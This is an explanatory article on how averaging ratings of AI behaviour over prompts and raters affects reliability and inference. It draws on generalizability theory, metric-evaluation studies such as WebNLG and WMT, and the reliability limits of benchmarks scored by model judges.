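# Averaging ratings of AI behaviour over prompts and raters: what it gains and what it hides

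## What is averaged when AI behaviour is rated

Ratings of AI behaviour are scores that people or AI models give to the responses of AI systems on traits such as warmth, honesty or sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A system here is an AI model, alone or together with its fixed settings and the software around it. A single rating depends heavily on what the system was responding to and who scored the response, so researchers usually collect many ratings of each system and average them into one number. Averaging removes much of the noise, but it also limits what researchers can conclude from the data. The statistical methods for working out both effects come largely from educational testing, where a student's score similarly depends on the essay question and the marker.

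### The rating table

In an invented study, six AI systems each respond twice to the same 30 prompts. A prompt is one input or scenario, and each is run twice because most systems respond somewhat differently each time. Three raters, who may be people or AI models (researchers call these models judges), score every response from 1 to 7 on four traits: warmth, honesty, sycophancy and caution. This gives one rating for each combination of system, prompt, run, rater and trait, or 6 × 30 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 4,320 ratings. Averaging over prompts, runs and raters leaves 24 system means, one for each system on each trait.

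How much a gap between two systems' mean ratings can mislead depends on why the individual ratings differ. The table below shows a small part of the study, with two raters' warmth ratings of two systems on two prompts, from one run. Both systems respond less warmly to the angry complaint than to the good news, and rater 2 is stricter than rater 1. The last two columns give alternative versions of System B's ratings.

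| Prompt | Rater | System A | System B, if rater 2 is only strict | System B, if rater 2 also likes its style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Good news | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Angry complaint | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Angry complaint | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

If rater 2 is only strict, System A leads by one point in every row. The complaint lowers both systems' scores by two points and the strict rater lowers both by one, so neither affects the gap. If rater 2 also likes System B's style, the lead disappears from the means, although nothing about System A has changed. Statisticians call this a system-by-rater interaction, because the raters disagree about which system scores higher as well as how generously to score. Adding prompts would not correct this as long as the same two raters kept the same leanings. Prompts can also favour particular systems, for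 instance if one developer had trained its system on many customer complaints.

According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), even the harmless differences cancel only if the things being compared share the same conditions, with the same weights. Suppose rater 2 had scored only System A and rater 1 only System B. Both means would then be 4.0, even if rater 2 were merely strict, and the difference in strictness would have hidden a real lead of one point.

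### Error variance and reliability

Generalizability theory is the branch of measurement theory that quantifies these effects. Lee Cronbach and his collaborators developed it in the 1960s, and Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) worked out the case in which scores vary with two aspects of the measuring procedure at once, such as prompts and raters. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, describes *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972) as the first comprehensive treatment. The theory divides the variance in individual ratings into variance components, one for each source of variation. In education the objects of measurement are normally students. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) replaces them with AI systems, and the algebra stays the same.

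When all systems share the same prompts and raters, four components matter for comparing them. The variance v_s reflects lasting differences between systems: it is the variance of the means they would have if every suitable prompt and every suitable rater took part. The component v_sp comes from prompts that favour particular systems, and v_sr from raters that do so. The residual, v_res, takes in everything else, including a rater's liking for one system on one prompt and plain inconsistency from one moment to the next. For a system mean over p prompts and r raters,

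error variance = v_sp/p + v_sr/r + v_res/(p × r)

reliability = v_s / (v_s + error variance)

Reliability, which the theory's literature calls the generalizability coefficient, is the share (from 0 to 1) of the variance in system means that reflects lasting differences between systems. Prompt difficulty and rater strictness cancel, so they do not appear in either formula.

This example applies the formulas with v_s = 0.10, v_sp = 0.30, v_sr = 0.05 and v_res = 0.60. Each system responds once to each prompt to keep the arithmetic simple.

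| Component | One rating | 30 prompts, one rater | 30 prompts, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_s, lasting differences between systems | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| v_sp, prompts that favour particular systems | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| v_sr, raters that favour particular systems | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| v_res, everything else | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Error variance | 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.033 |
| Reliability | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

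A single rating is nearly worthless here. Averaging one rater's ratings over thirty prompts raises reliability to 0.56. Most of the remaining error comes from that rater's leanings, the smallest component in the first column, which account for 0.05 of the 0.08 error variance. More prompts cannot reduce this part, but adding two more raters raises reliability to 0.75.

When each system responds only once to a prompt, all three raters score the same response. A lucky response raises all three scores, so v_sp includes that luck along with any lasting advantage the system has on that prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the related point that a study that treats one response as typical of a prompt will attribute sampling variation to the prompt. If raters score each response only once, the residual also combines a rater's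 stable preference for one system on one prompt with random variation in scoring. Anand notes that the two cannot then be distinguished, and for this reason had each judge score every response three times.

An older and simpler formula often stands in for all this. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K ratings, when a single rating has reliability ρ, as

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

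The Spearman-Brown formula follows from the reliability formula above when there is only one source of noise. If that source has variance v_e, the average has reliability v_s/(v_s + v_e/K), and substituting ρ = v_s/(v_s + v_e) gives Spearman-Brown. The formula fails when there are two sources of noise. In the example ρ is 0.095, so the formula gives 0.76 for 30 ratings, but one rater scoring 30 prompts achieves only 0.56. The estimate is too high because the formula divides all the noise variance by 30, including the part from the rater's leanings, which averaging over prompts does not reduce. Brennan shows the same failure with students who each write on three essay prompts for two raters, with a reliability of 0.74. Doubling the number of prompts would raise the reliability to 0.82, but Spearman-Brown predicts 0.85.

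The figure of 0.76 is correct if a different rater scores each of the 30 prompts and rates all the systems on it. Each prompt then brings a new rater's leanings, so v_sr is divided by 30 like the other terms. Each system's mean uses only 30 ratings but is about as reliable as a mean of 90 ratings from a fixed panel of three. This design needs 30 raters, which are easier to find among people than among AI models.

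The largest component of variance differs between fields and has to be measured. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, analyses a Californian science assessment in which three raters scored students on five practical tasks. The raters ranked the students almost identically (the student-by-rater component was 0.000), while the student-by-task component, at 0.493, exceeded the variance between students, at 0.298. Five tasks and three raters gave a reliability of 0.73, whereas ten tasks and one rater would give 0.82 with fewer ratings per student (10 instead of 15). Adding tasks and cutting raters may not work as well for ratings of AI behaviour, which often lack trained raters and an agreed scoring scheme.

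A small pilot can be used to choose the design of the main study, a step that generalizability theory calls a decision study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts this step to automated rating, where extra prompts, reworded instructions and repeated runs all use the same resource, model calls. The recommended design still depends on which prompts and judges were in the pilot, so the method is better for diagnosing sources of error than for prescribing a design.

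Reliability also depends on how much the systems in the study differ. If the six systems were more alike, so that v_s fell from 0.10 to 0.05, reliability with three raters and 30 prompts of the same quality would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72 per cent and varied only the spread in quality among the answers it scored. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A low coefficient may therefore reflect poor raters or similar systems.

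All these figures concern comparisons. The effects of hard prompts and strict raters can cancel out when two systems are compared, but not when the claim is about one system's score, such as that it scores above 5 for honesty. For such claims, Brennan includes prompt difficulty and rater strictness in the error, which lowers the figure for his three essay prompts and two raters from 0.74 to 0.68.

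### Fixed and random factors

The formulas above treat the prompts and raters as samples from larger populations. Statisticians call such factors random. A factor is fixed when the claim concerns only the particular prompts, raters or systems in the study. The researcher chooses whether to treat a factor as random or fixed, but the wording of the conclusion has to match that choice.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies a classic warning from psycholinguistics to claims about what GPT-4 can do. In a thought experiment that Edmund Coleman proposed in 1964 and Herbert Clark took up in 1973, two experimenters compare people's responses to nouns and verbs. Each picks some nouns and some verbs at random and tests many participants. One finds reliably higher values for nouns and the other for verbs. Both results hold for the words tested, but neither experimenter has learned anything about nouns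 and verbs in general, because each treated a sample of words as if it were the whole language. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

Treating raters as fixed moves the term v_sr/r in the reliability formula from the error to the signal, so the leanings of these particular raters count as part of what the study is measuring. For 30 prompts and one rater in the example, reliability rises from 0.56 to (0.10 + 0.05)/0.18, or 0.83, with no new ratings. The 0.83 describes how well the ranking would hold up if the same rater scored 30 new prompts, while the 0.56 allows for a new rater as well. In Brennan's essay example, fixing the prompts but not the raters similarly raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can no longer draw inferences about other prompts.

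With only one rater, only the higher figure can be calculated, because the data contain no disagreement between raters from which to estimate v_sr. Zhu similarly notes that when a single judge works under a single instruction, its errors mix with the other components and no later calculation can separate them.

Whether raters are treated as fixed or random can reverse a conclusion. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own comparison of eight language models that summarised the emotion of a sentence in emojis. Three Bangla speakers rated every system's output for 290 sentences, giving a complete table of 6,960 ratings. To test for differences between systems, an analyst divides the variation between system means by the variation that noise alone would produce. This ratio, F, should be near 1 if the systems do not differ. With raters fixed, F was 18.62,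 and 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. With raters random, F was 0.59 and no pair differed significantly. A test with three raters can miss sizeable differences, so the second result does not prove that the systems are equal, but it does mean that the original ranking reflected the tastes of three people and there are no good grounds for extending it to other Bangla speakers.

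Treating raters as random makes most sense when one can say what population they come from. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its two human raters and seven AI raters as representative of larger universes of raters. This is a familiar idealisation for trained human markers, but it is harder to justify for AI raters because few developers supply the models. Without this assumption, though, every conclusion would apply only to the raters that took part.

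### Three kinds of claim

Whether the systems are treated as fixed or random depends on what researchers want to conclude about them, and the number of systems matters here.

In some studies, the only claim is that two named systems differ, such as that System A is warmer than System B. The systems are then fixed, but the prompts must be treated as random if the claim extends beyond the 30 in the study, and so must the raters if it extends beyond the three. Two systems are enough, since adding both prompts and raters can make the comparison as precise as needed. Anand gives the smallest gap that a design can distinguish from noise as about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), which is 0.51 points for 30 prompts and three raters in the example. This formula does not include the variance between systems, v_s, so it doesn't matter here that a handful of systems gives only a very rough estimate of it.

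A claim about named systems can still be wrong because of the raters. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) treats the models as fixed and its three raters as random, which suits its purpose, and reports a rater variance of only 0.0014 as a sign of consistency. But that variance measures only how much the raters differed in overall leniency, which cancels out of comparisons between models when every rater scores every model. It would not reflect disagreement about which model wrote the better code.

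Other studies claim that one kind of system behaves differently from another, for example that models trained to reason at length are more honest than models that answer at once. Now the systems stand in for others of their kind, including ones that nobody has built yet, and they must count as a random sample along with the prompts and raters. Suppose that the invented study had three systems of each kind, and take 0.10 as the variance between systems within a kind. The standard error of the difference between the two kinds, a measure of how far it would vary from one sample of systems to the next, is √(2 × (0.10 + 0.033)/3), or 0.30 points. Unlimited prompts and raters would bring it down only to 0.26. Twelve systems of each kind, scored by one rater instead of three, would bring it to 0.17. (The calculation assumes that no prompt or rater favours a whole kind of system; if one does, the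 uncertainty is larger.)

The reliability of a ranking also depends on what counts as a system. Hardy and colleagues studied benchmarks of practical tasks for AI agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools). Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of models regardless of scaffold had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. If a model happens to suit one scaffold, its higher score with that scaffold is useful to someone buying the pair but misleading to someone ranking models.

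The remaining claim is that some property of systems correlates with a trait, for example that larger models are warmer or more recent ones less sycophantic. Again the systems must count as a sample, and each one contributes a single point to the graph. Averaging places those points more accurately. Noise in the systems' mean ratings multiplies the correlation, on average, by the square root of the means' reliability, so a true correlation of 0.50 would appear on average as about 0.15 with one rating per system and as 0.43 with 30 prompts and three raters. Averaging doesn't add points, however, and with only six systems, chance alone can produce a strong correlation.

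A regression on the unaveraged ratings that treats the invented study's 1,080 warmth ratings as independent observations will give misleadingly narrow margins of error. This is pseudo-replication, the counting of repeated measurements of a few systems as if they were separate systems. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated responses from one model may be independent draws from that model, but they are not independent in the way that responses from different people are. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers fix the unit of analysis in advance and average when the claim concerns the averages. Otherwise, they can use a method that keeps track of which ratings belong together, such as a mixed-effects model. This is a regression on the unaveraged ratings that estimates the variation due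 to systems, prompts and raters along with the effect of interest. It uses more of the data than six averages do, but a claim about kinds of system or their properties would still be based on only six systems.

### The two costs of averaging

Averaging over prompts and raters leaves a study with one data point per system. The 1,080 warmth ratings, which only ever covered six systems, become six means. These means don't show how much the ratings varied across prompts and raters, which a reader needs to know to judge how precise each mean is. When researchers also average over traits to report one composite score per system, they can hide differences on individual traits. If two systems differ by a full point on sycophancy and match on the other three traits, their composites differ by a quarter of a point. With an equal and opposite difference in warmth, their composites would be the same.

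## A text-generation contest with few systems

Ratings from the 2017 WebNLG contest led to two quite different sets of results, depending on whether the analyst averaged them first. Entrants built systems, now long obsolete, that turned database facts into sentences. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes the input as a set of RDF triples, which are facts in three parts, such as a building, the relation "located in" and a city.

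### Nine systems and 2,007 texts

Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, sampled 223 sets of triples, each a prompt in the sense used above, and took the texts that nine of the systems had produced from them, 2,007 in all. The prompts covered 15 subject categories and contained one to five triples each. Three crowdworkers rated each text on three-point scales for semantic adequacy (whether the text conveys the facts), grammaticality and fluency. Shimorina also scored the texts with BLEU, METEOR and TER, automatic metrics that compare a text with human-written reference texts, of which there were three per prompt on average. Developers like such metrics because they are cheap, so it matters whether the scores agree with human ratings.

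Shimorina measured agreement at two levels with Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders. At the text level, each text contributes its own metric score and human rating. At the system level, each system contributes one overall metric score and one overall human rating, so the correlation is computed from nine points.

| | Text level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 2,007 | 9 |
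| METEOR with semantic adequacy | 0.73 (p < 0.001) | significant (p < 0.001) |
| The other eight pairings of a metric with a human rating | 0.49 to 0.59 (all p < 0.001) | none significant |

Taken alone, the text-level results suggest that all three metrics track human judgment, whereas the system-level results seem to support only METEOR, and only for adequacy. Much of this contrast comes from the thresholds for significance. With 2,007 independent points, a Pearson correlation of about 0.04 is enough for p < 0.05. With nine points, it takes about 0.67, or about 0.83 after a standard correction for testing nine pairings at once. Correlations of 0.49 to 0.59, as found at the text level, would therefore not be significant at the system level. The system-level results are weak evidence either for or against BLEU and TER.

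Shimorina notes that researchers with only one or a few systems tend to resort to text-level correlations, where having more data points makes significance easier to reach. She favours the text level because it is more useful for analysing errors. That is a good reason when the aim is to find bad sentences, but not when it is to learn whether a metric can pick the better system. For that purpose, the extra data points may be much less useful than they appear.

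### Why the two correlations can differ

The text-level correlation measures whether texts with higher metric scores also have higher human ratings, and the system-level correlation measures the same for each system's average score and average rating. If a prompt contains five awkward triples that most systems handle badly, the metric scores and human ratings will both be low for all nine texts on that prompt. This raises the text-level correlation even if the metric cannot distinguish one system from another, but the effect cancels in the system averages.

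For Pearson correlations, and with equally many texts from each system, the relation between the levels is exact:

text-level correlation = √(b_x × b_y) × r_between + √((1 − b_x) × (1 − b_y)) × r_within

Here b_x and b_y are the shares of the variance in metric scores and in human ratings that lie between systems. The correlation between system means is r_between, and r_within is the correlation among texts after subtracting each system's mean. If both shares are 5%, the weights on r_between and r_within are 0.05 and 0.95, so the text-level correlation depends very little on r_between. With r_within = 0.6 and r_between = −0.5, the text-level correlation is 0.545. A metric could therefore correlate fairly well with human ratings at the text level and still tend to rank systems in the wrong order.

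The sociologist William Robinson made this problem famous in 1950 with figures from the 1930 US census. Across states, the correlation between the share of foreign-born residents and the illiteracy rate was −0.53, but across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.12. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate, but they had tended to settle in states where most other people could read. Drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between groups is now called the ecological fallacy. In the evaluation of AI systems, the risk is often the reverse, drawing conclusions about systems from correlations between texts, but the formula above applies to both.

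One way to remove the effect of prompt difficulty is to compare the systems' texts on each prompt separately and then average the correlations over prompts. Papers use conflicting names for the result. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, call it a summary-level correlation. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls it sample-level, and uses "summary-level" for the correlation over all texts pooled together. Readers therefore need the formula to know which one a paper reports. Averaging over 223 prompts makes the result steadier, but each of the 223 correlations would still compare the same nine systems.

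### Counting texts as if they were systems

The other reason for the contrast in the WebNLG results is that the text-level test treats all 2,007 texts as independent. Texts from one system share its strengths and weaknesses, and texts on one prompt share its difficulty. This dependence hardly matters for a claim about these nine systems. Even if the nine texts on each prompt counted as a single observation, leaving 223 observations, a correlation of about 0.22 would reach p < 0.001, and the lowest in the study was 0.49. Metric scores vary from text to text, so additional texts provide information about how scores and ratings correlate.

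The error becomes serious when researchers correlate ratings with a property that has only one value per system, such as size or release date. This is the pseudo-replication described in the previous section.

The damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a study has six systems with 200 ratings each, and lasting differences between systems make up 5% of the variance in ratings. Because ratings of one system resemble each other, the variance of a system mean is larger than it would be for 200 independent ratings, by a factor of

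1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

The real standard error is therefore about 3.3 times the one the test uses. Even if the property has nothing to do with the ratings, the correlation will be significant at the 5% level about 55% of the time. Collecting more ratings raises this false-alarm rate, to almost 80% with 1,000 ratings of each system.

### Why averaging loses no power here

It can look as if averaging 1,200 ratings into six means throws away most of the data. For a property that varies only between systems, and with equally many ratings of each system, nothing is lost. To see why, write rating j of system i as

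y_ij = a + b × x_i + s_i + e_ij

where x_i is the property, b is its effect, s_i is whatever else is distinctive about the system, and e_ij is noise that is independent from one rating to the next. Now subtract the system's mean from each of its ratings. The terms a, b × x_i and s_i all drop out, because they are the same for every rating of that system, and only noise remains. The differences between ratings of the same system therefore contain no information about b.

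With n ratings per system, the mean for system i is a + b × x_i plus an error with variance v_s + v_e/n, where v_s is the variance of s_i and v_e is the variance of the noise. This variance is the same for every system, so an ordinary regression is right to weight the means equally. Its significance test compares the variation that the property explains with the remaining variation between systems, using k − 2 degrees of freedom for k systems. The correct test in a mixed-effects model compares the same two quantities, each multiplied by n because the model uses individual ratings instead of means. The n cancels, so the two tests give the same p-value.

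Shared prompts do not change this result, because their difficulty cancels. In practice, software can still give a different answer, because some programs compare the test statistic with a normal distribution, which is too lenient for so few systems, or because the program estimates v_s as zero. Even so, a test that treats the 1,200 ratings as independent only seems to have more power than a test on the six means.

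The equivalence has limits. If some systems have many more ratings than others, their means should get more weight, and a mixed-effects model can provide it. If the property, such as whether the user sounds upset, varies from prompt to prompt, differences within a system are informative, and averaging over prompts discards them. If the systems are related, as when one model is a retrained version of another, neither test is reliable unless the analysis accounts for this.

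### How many systems a correlation needs

Since each system is one data point, the number of systems limits the power of the study. With ten systems, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to reach p < 0.05. For a true correlation ρ between the property and the system means, a standard approximation based on Fisher's transformation of the correlation gives

power ≈ Φ(√(k − 3) × artanh(ρ) − 1.96)

where k is the number of systems, artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent and Φ converts a standard normal score into a probability. For ρ = 0.5 and ten systems, the expression in brackets is 2.65 × 0.549 − 1.96 = −0.51, so the power is about 31%. With nine systems, as in the WebNLG data, it is 27%, even without a correction for multiple tests. It takes about 29 systems to reach the conventional target of 80%.

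Those figures apply to correlations with the system means as measured. Noise in the means lowers the correlation, so a study with a fixed budget has to choose between more systems and more ratings of each. Suppose the budget covers 1,200 ratings, lasting differences between systems account for 5% of the variance in ratings, and the other 95% is independent noise. Suppose also that the property is measured perfectly and has a true correlation of 0.5 with the systems' lasting differences. The reliability of a mean of n ratings is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95/n), and the expected correlation is 0.5 times the square root of that reliability.

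| Systems | Ratings of each | Reliability of the means | Expected correlation | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 15% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 49% |
| 60 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 81% |

The design with 60 systems has by far the most power, even though its means are the least reliable. About half the variance in those means is noise, but the larger number of systems more than compensates. With six systems, even unlimited ratings would raise the power only from 15% to 16%. A correlation among six systems also has to be at least 0.81 to be significant, so a significant result would overstate a true correlation of 0.5.

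The calculation also assumes that the systems are independent draws from one population, that system means and the property are normally distributed, and that the test is two-sided. It ignores the cost of adding a system and the effects of raters and prompts that favour particular systems, which would not shrink in proportion to the number of ratings. Finding 60 systems that are not closely related to one another may be the hardest condition to meet.

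More ratings help much more when the claim is about two named systems. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, collected human ratings of summaries and calculated how often a comparison would detect a real difference between two systems. For pairs one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, it would do so about 20% of the time with 100 texts and 50% with 500.

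### Evidence from summarisation and translation

Later studies of automatic metrics measured how unstable system-level correlations are. Deutsch, Dror and Roth used bootstrapping, which recalculates a result many times on data sets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original. On SummEval, a collection with 16 summarisation systems and 100 source documents, they redrew both the prompts and the systems. They compared human ratings with ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of systems the two scores put in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the system-level correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84. They calculated that ROUGE-2 could be ordering anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs wrongly. On an older collection with 58 systems but only 48 sets of documents, the interval was much narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74. The collections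 differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if the number of systems mattered most.

A further experiment supports the same explanation more directly. Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly split the systems and documents in half, calculated an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. On a collection with 25 systems, the system-level intervals contained that correlation 68% of the time when they redrew only the documents, 80% when they redrew only the systems and 94% when they redrew both. They treat 95% as the ideal, which is a little strict because the correlation in the other half is itself a noisy estimate. A correct 95% interval would contain an equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. By either standard, redrawing only the documents, which treats the systems as fixed, gives intervals that are too narrow for a claim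 about new systems.

One easy improvement is to reduce noise in the metric's scores, because a metric can score every text, while people can judge only a small sample. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, therefore calculated each system's metric score from all 11,490 test documents instead of the 100 that people had judged. Confidence intervals for the correlations narrowed by 51% on average in one collection and 16% in another. They computed these intervals by resampling only the documents, so the gain applies to the particular 16 or 25 systems and doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few.

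The choice of systems matters as well as their number. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the results of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs annual contests for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. Among 22 systems that translated from English into German, a metric called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Without two unusually bad systems, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2 had given the worst system a low score, which was enough to produce the high correlation. The correlation for BLEU, another metric, fell less, from 0.97 to 0.81.

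Dropping outliers is not always right, because it can hide a serious error in a metric's scores. This was the case among systems translating from Gujarati into English, where removing one outlier raised the correlation for YiSi-2 from −0.57 to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues also calculated correlations for small groups of systems ranked next to each other. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human ranking on the systems in second to fifth place but disagreed perfectly on the top four, although the two groups shared three systems. With so few systems, so close in quality, the correlation is nearly worthless.

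Developers mostly want to compare systems that are close in quality. In a survey of summarisation papers, Deutsch, Dror and Roth found an average reported improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1. When they counted only pairs of systems no more than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgment was 0.08 in one collection and 0.00 in the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. Few pairs were this close, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that there may not be enough human ratings to order them correctly, so the near-zero values are rough estimates. They still show that the overall correlations came largely from easier pairs, whose scores were further apart.

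Human averages are also noisy, which limits how well any metric can appear to do. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, looked at 1,324 pairs of translation systems and estimated how often the human ratings would favour the wrong system by chance. They found that even a perfect metric would disagree with the human ratings on about 5% of pairs. But this noise explained little of the disagreement between people and actual metrics. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a text with a reference, disagreed with people on 10.2% of pairs. With unlimited human ratings and test sentences, it would still have been wrong on 8.6%. Most of its error was therefore a consistent bias towards the wrong system, which averaging does not remove.

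Wei and Jia's analysis assumes that human ratings are right on average but vary a lot. Detecting a difference of one point on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgments, even if raters always gave each text its correct score, because texts from the same system differ so much in quality. BERTScore was about as accurate as an average of 600 human judgments per system. A small human study can therefore be less accurate than a slightly biased metric, but this conclusion depends on treating the average crowdworker's opinion as the truth.

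### Metric evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still report correlations at both levels. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which compares automatic scores with human judgments of how well models fill gaps in stories, calculates one correlation across system means and another within each prompt. Which method works better also still depends on the level. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models did well at judging whole translation systems, but older metrics that use reference translations did better on individual segments, usually sentences or short passages. Someone choosing a judge would need to know whether it will rate systems or segments.

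Other recent work has changed the measure of agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes correlating differences in scores instead of the scores themselves. It compares the gap in metric scores between two systems' translations of the same segment with the gap in human scores, which largely cancels the segment's difficulty. For whole systems, a common alternative to correlation is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the human ratings put in the same order. An outlier cannot inflate this measure as it can a Pearson correlation, although easy pairs still count towards it. A newer version, soft pairwise accuracy, also accounts for the statistical confidence with which each set of scores separates the two systems.

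Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose combining metrics with human ratings instead of using one to replace the other. Suppose people have rated two systems' translations of a few segments, and a metric has scored both systems on many more. The estimated gap between the systems is

human gap on the rated segments + λ × (metric gap on the unrated segments − metric gap on the rated segments)

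where λ sets how much weight the metric receives. If the rated segments are a random sample, the two metric gaps are equal on average, so any bias in the metric cancels. What remains is a correction for the luck of which segments people happened to rate. When unrated segments greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation, across segments, between the human gaps and the metric gaps. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36%.

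The saving makes it cheaper to compare named systems, and so could leave money for rating more of them. The organisers of WMT's translation contest are having people rate more systems in another way. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system entered in the 2026 contest, with no preselection by automatic metrics. Preselection would leave fewer systems for calculating a system-level correlation, and the metrics under study would have helped to choose them.

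## Chat benchmarks scored by model judges

Developers often test chatbots on open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer, and have another AI model score the responses. Model judges are cheap, so developers can easily add prompts to make a benchmark more precise, but only up to a point, because more prompts don't remove a judge's bias towards one system's style. In a single-author 2026 preprint, Anand measures this limit for three public benchmarks and one new set of prompts. Anand supplies the data and code only on request, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

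### The limit with one judge

With one judge, the error variance of a system mean is v_sr + (v_sp + v_res)/p. Adding prompts shrinks the part divided by p towards zero, but leaves v_sr, the variance from the judge's leanings towards particular systems, as it was. Reliability therefore approaches

v_s / (v_s + v_sr)

and cannot exceed it. In the invented study, this limit is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. One judge scoring 300 prompts achieves 0.65, which is close to the limit but below the 0.75 that three judges achieve with 30 prompts and less than a third as many ratings. Three judges also raise the limit itself, to 0.86, because their separate leanings partly average out.

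Near the limit, small gains become extremely expensive. With one judge, the number of prompts needed for a reliability of R is

p = (v_sp + v_res) / (v_s × (1 − R)/R − v_sr)

In the example, a reliability of 0.60 takes 54 prompts, 0.65 takes 234 and 0.66 takes 594. No number of prompts gives 0.67.

The limit also applies to human raters, but not to claims about one particular judge's preferences. For those claims the judge is fixed, so more prompts always help.

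The formula assumes that averaging k judges divides v_sr by k. Anand checked this by putting the judges into random groups of two and three, averaging each group's scores and measuring how much the groups disagreed. The disagreement was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted amount. A benchmark that reports only a panel's average therefore gets about the reduction in v_sr that the formula predicts.

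The limit of a benchmark with one judge cannot be found from the benchmark's own results, and other reliability statistics do not help. For example, Zhu describes a coefficient of 0.52, calculated from one judge's verdicts, that would have been the same if the judge had made no errors.

### Measured limits on four sets of prompts

Anand collected 373,019 judgments. Most of the analysis covers 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). They responded to prompts from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which normally have 80, 500 and 805 prompts, but Anand used at most 43 from each. A fourth set consisted of prompts that Anand selected because a few trial systems scored very differently on them. It covered 59 systems, including 23 duplicates to test for false alarms. Nine model judges gave each response an overall score from 0 to 5, three times.

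Anand included three of the nine judges to show how much the choice of judge matters. They were an outdated model, a deliberately weak one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel, accessed through a different provider. The main results use the other six judges, all current models.

| Prompts | Limit with one judge, six current judges (95% interval) | Limit with one judge, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, all nine |
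|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 (0.68 to 0.87) | 0.600 | 5 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 (0.71 to 0.90) | 0.706 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 (0.86 to 0.95) | 0.792 | 1 | 2 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.929 (0.89 to 0.95) | 0.746 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers of judges needed assume 30 prompts and three scorings of each response. With current judges, three of the four sets can exceed 0.8, a conventional standard, using a single judge and enough prompts. MT-Bench's limit is 0.002 too low, so a small error in the estimate could overturn the claim that no number of prompts would be enough. This matters little in practice, because even with a limit slightly above 0.8, MT-Bench would still need hundreds more prompts to reach it.

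A reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing which judges it covers, as the gap between the six-judge and nine-judge results shows. The six current judges come from only two developers. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between judges from different model families as between judges from the same family. A panel from one developer may therefore look more reliable than a more varied panel would. Running one model through two providers adds almost no variety, because the two copies disagreed only 1% to 5% as much as different current models did.

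Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls per system between prompts and judges. For MT-Bench, the best split is 30 prompts and four judges for 120 calls, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080 calls. In both cases each judge should score each response once.

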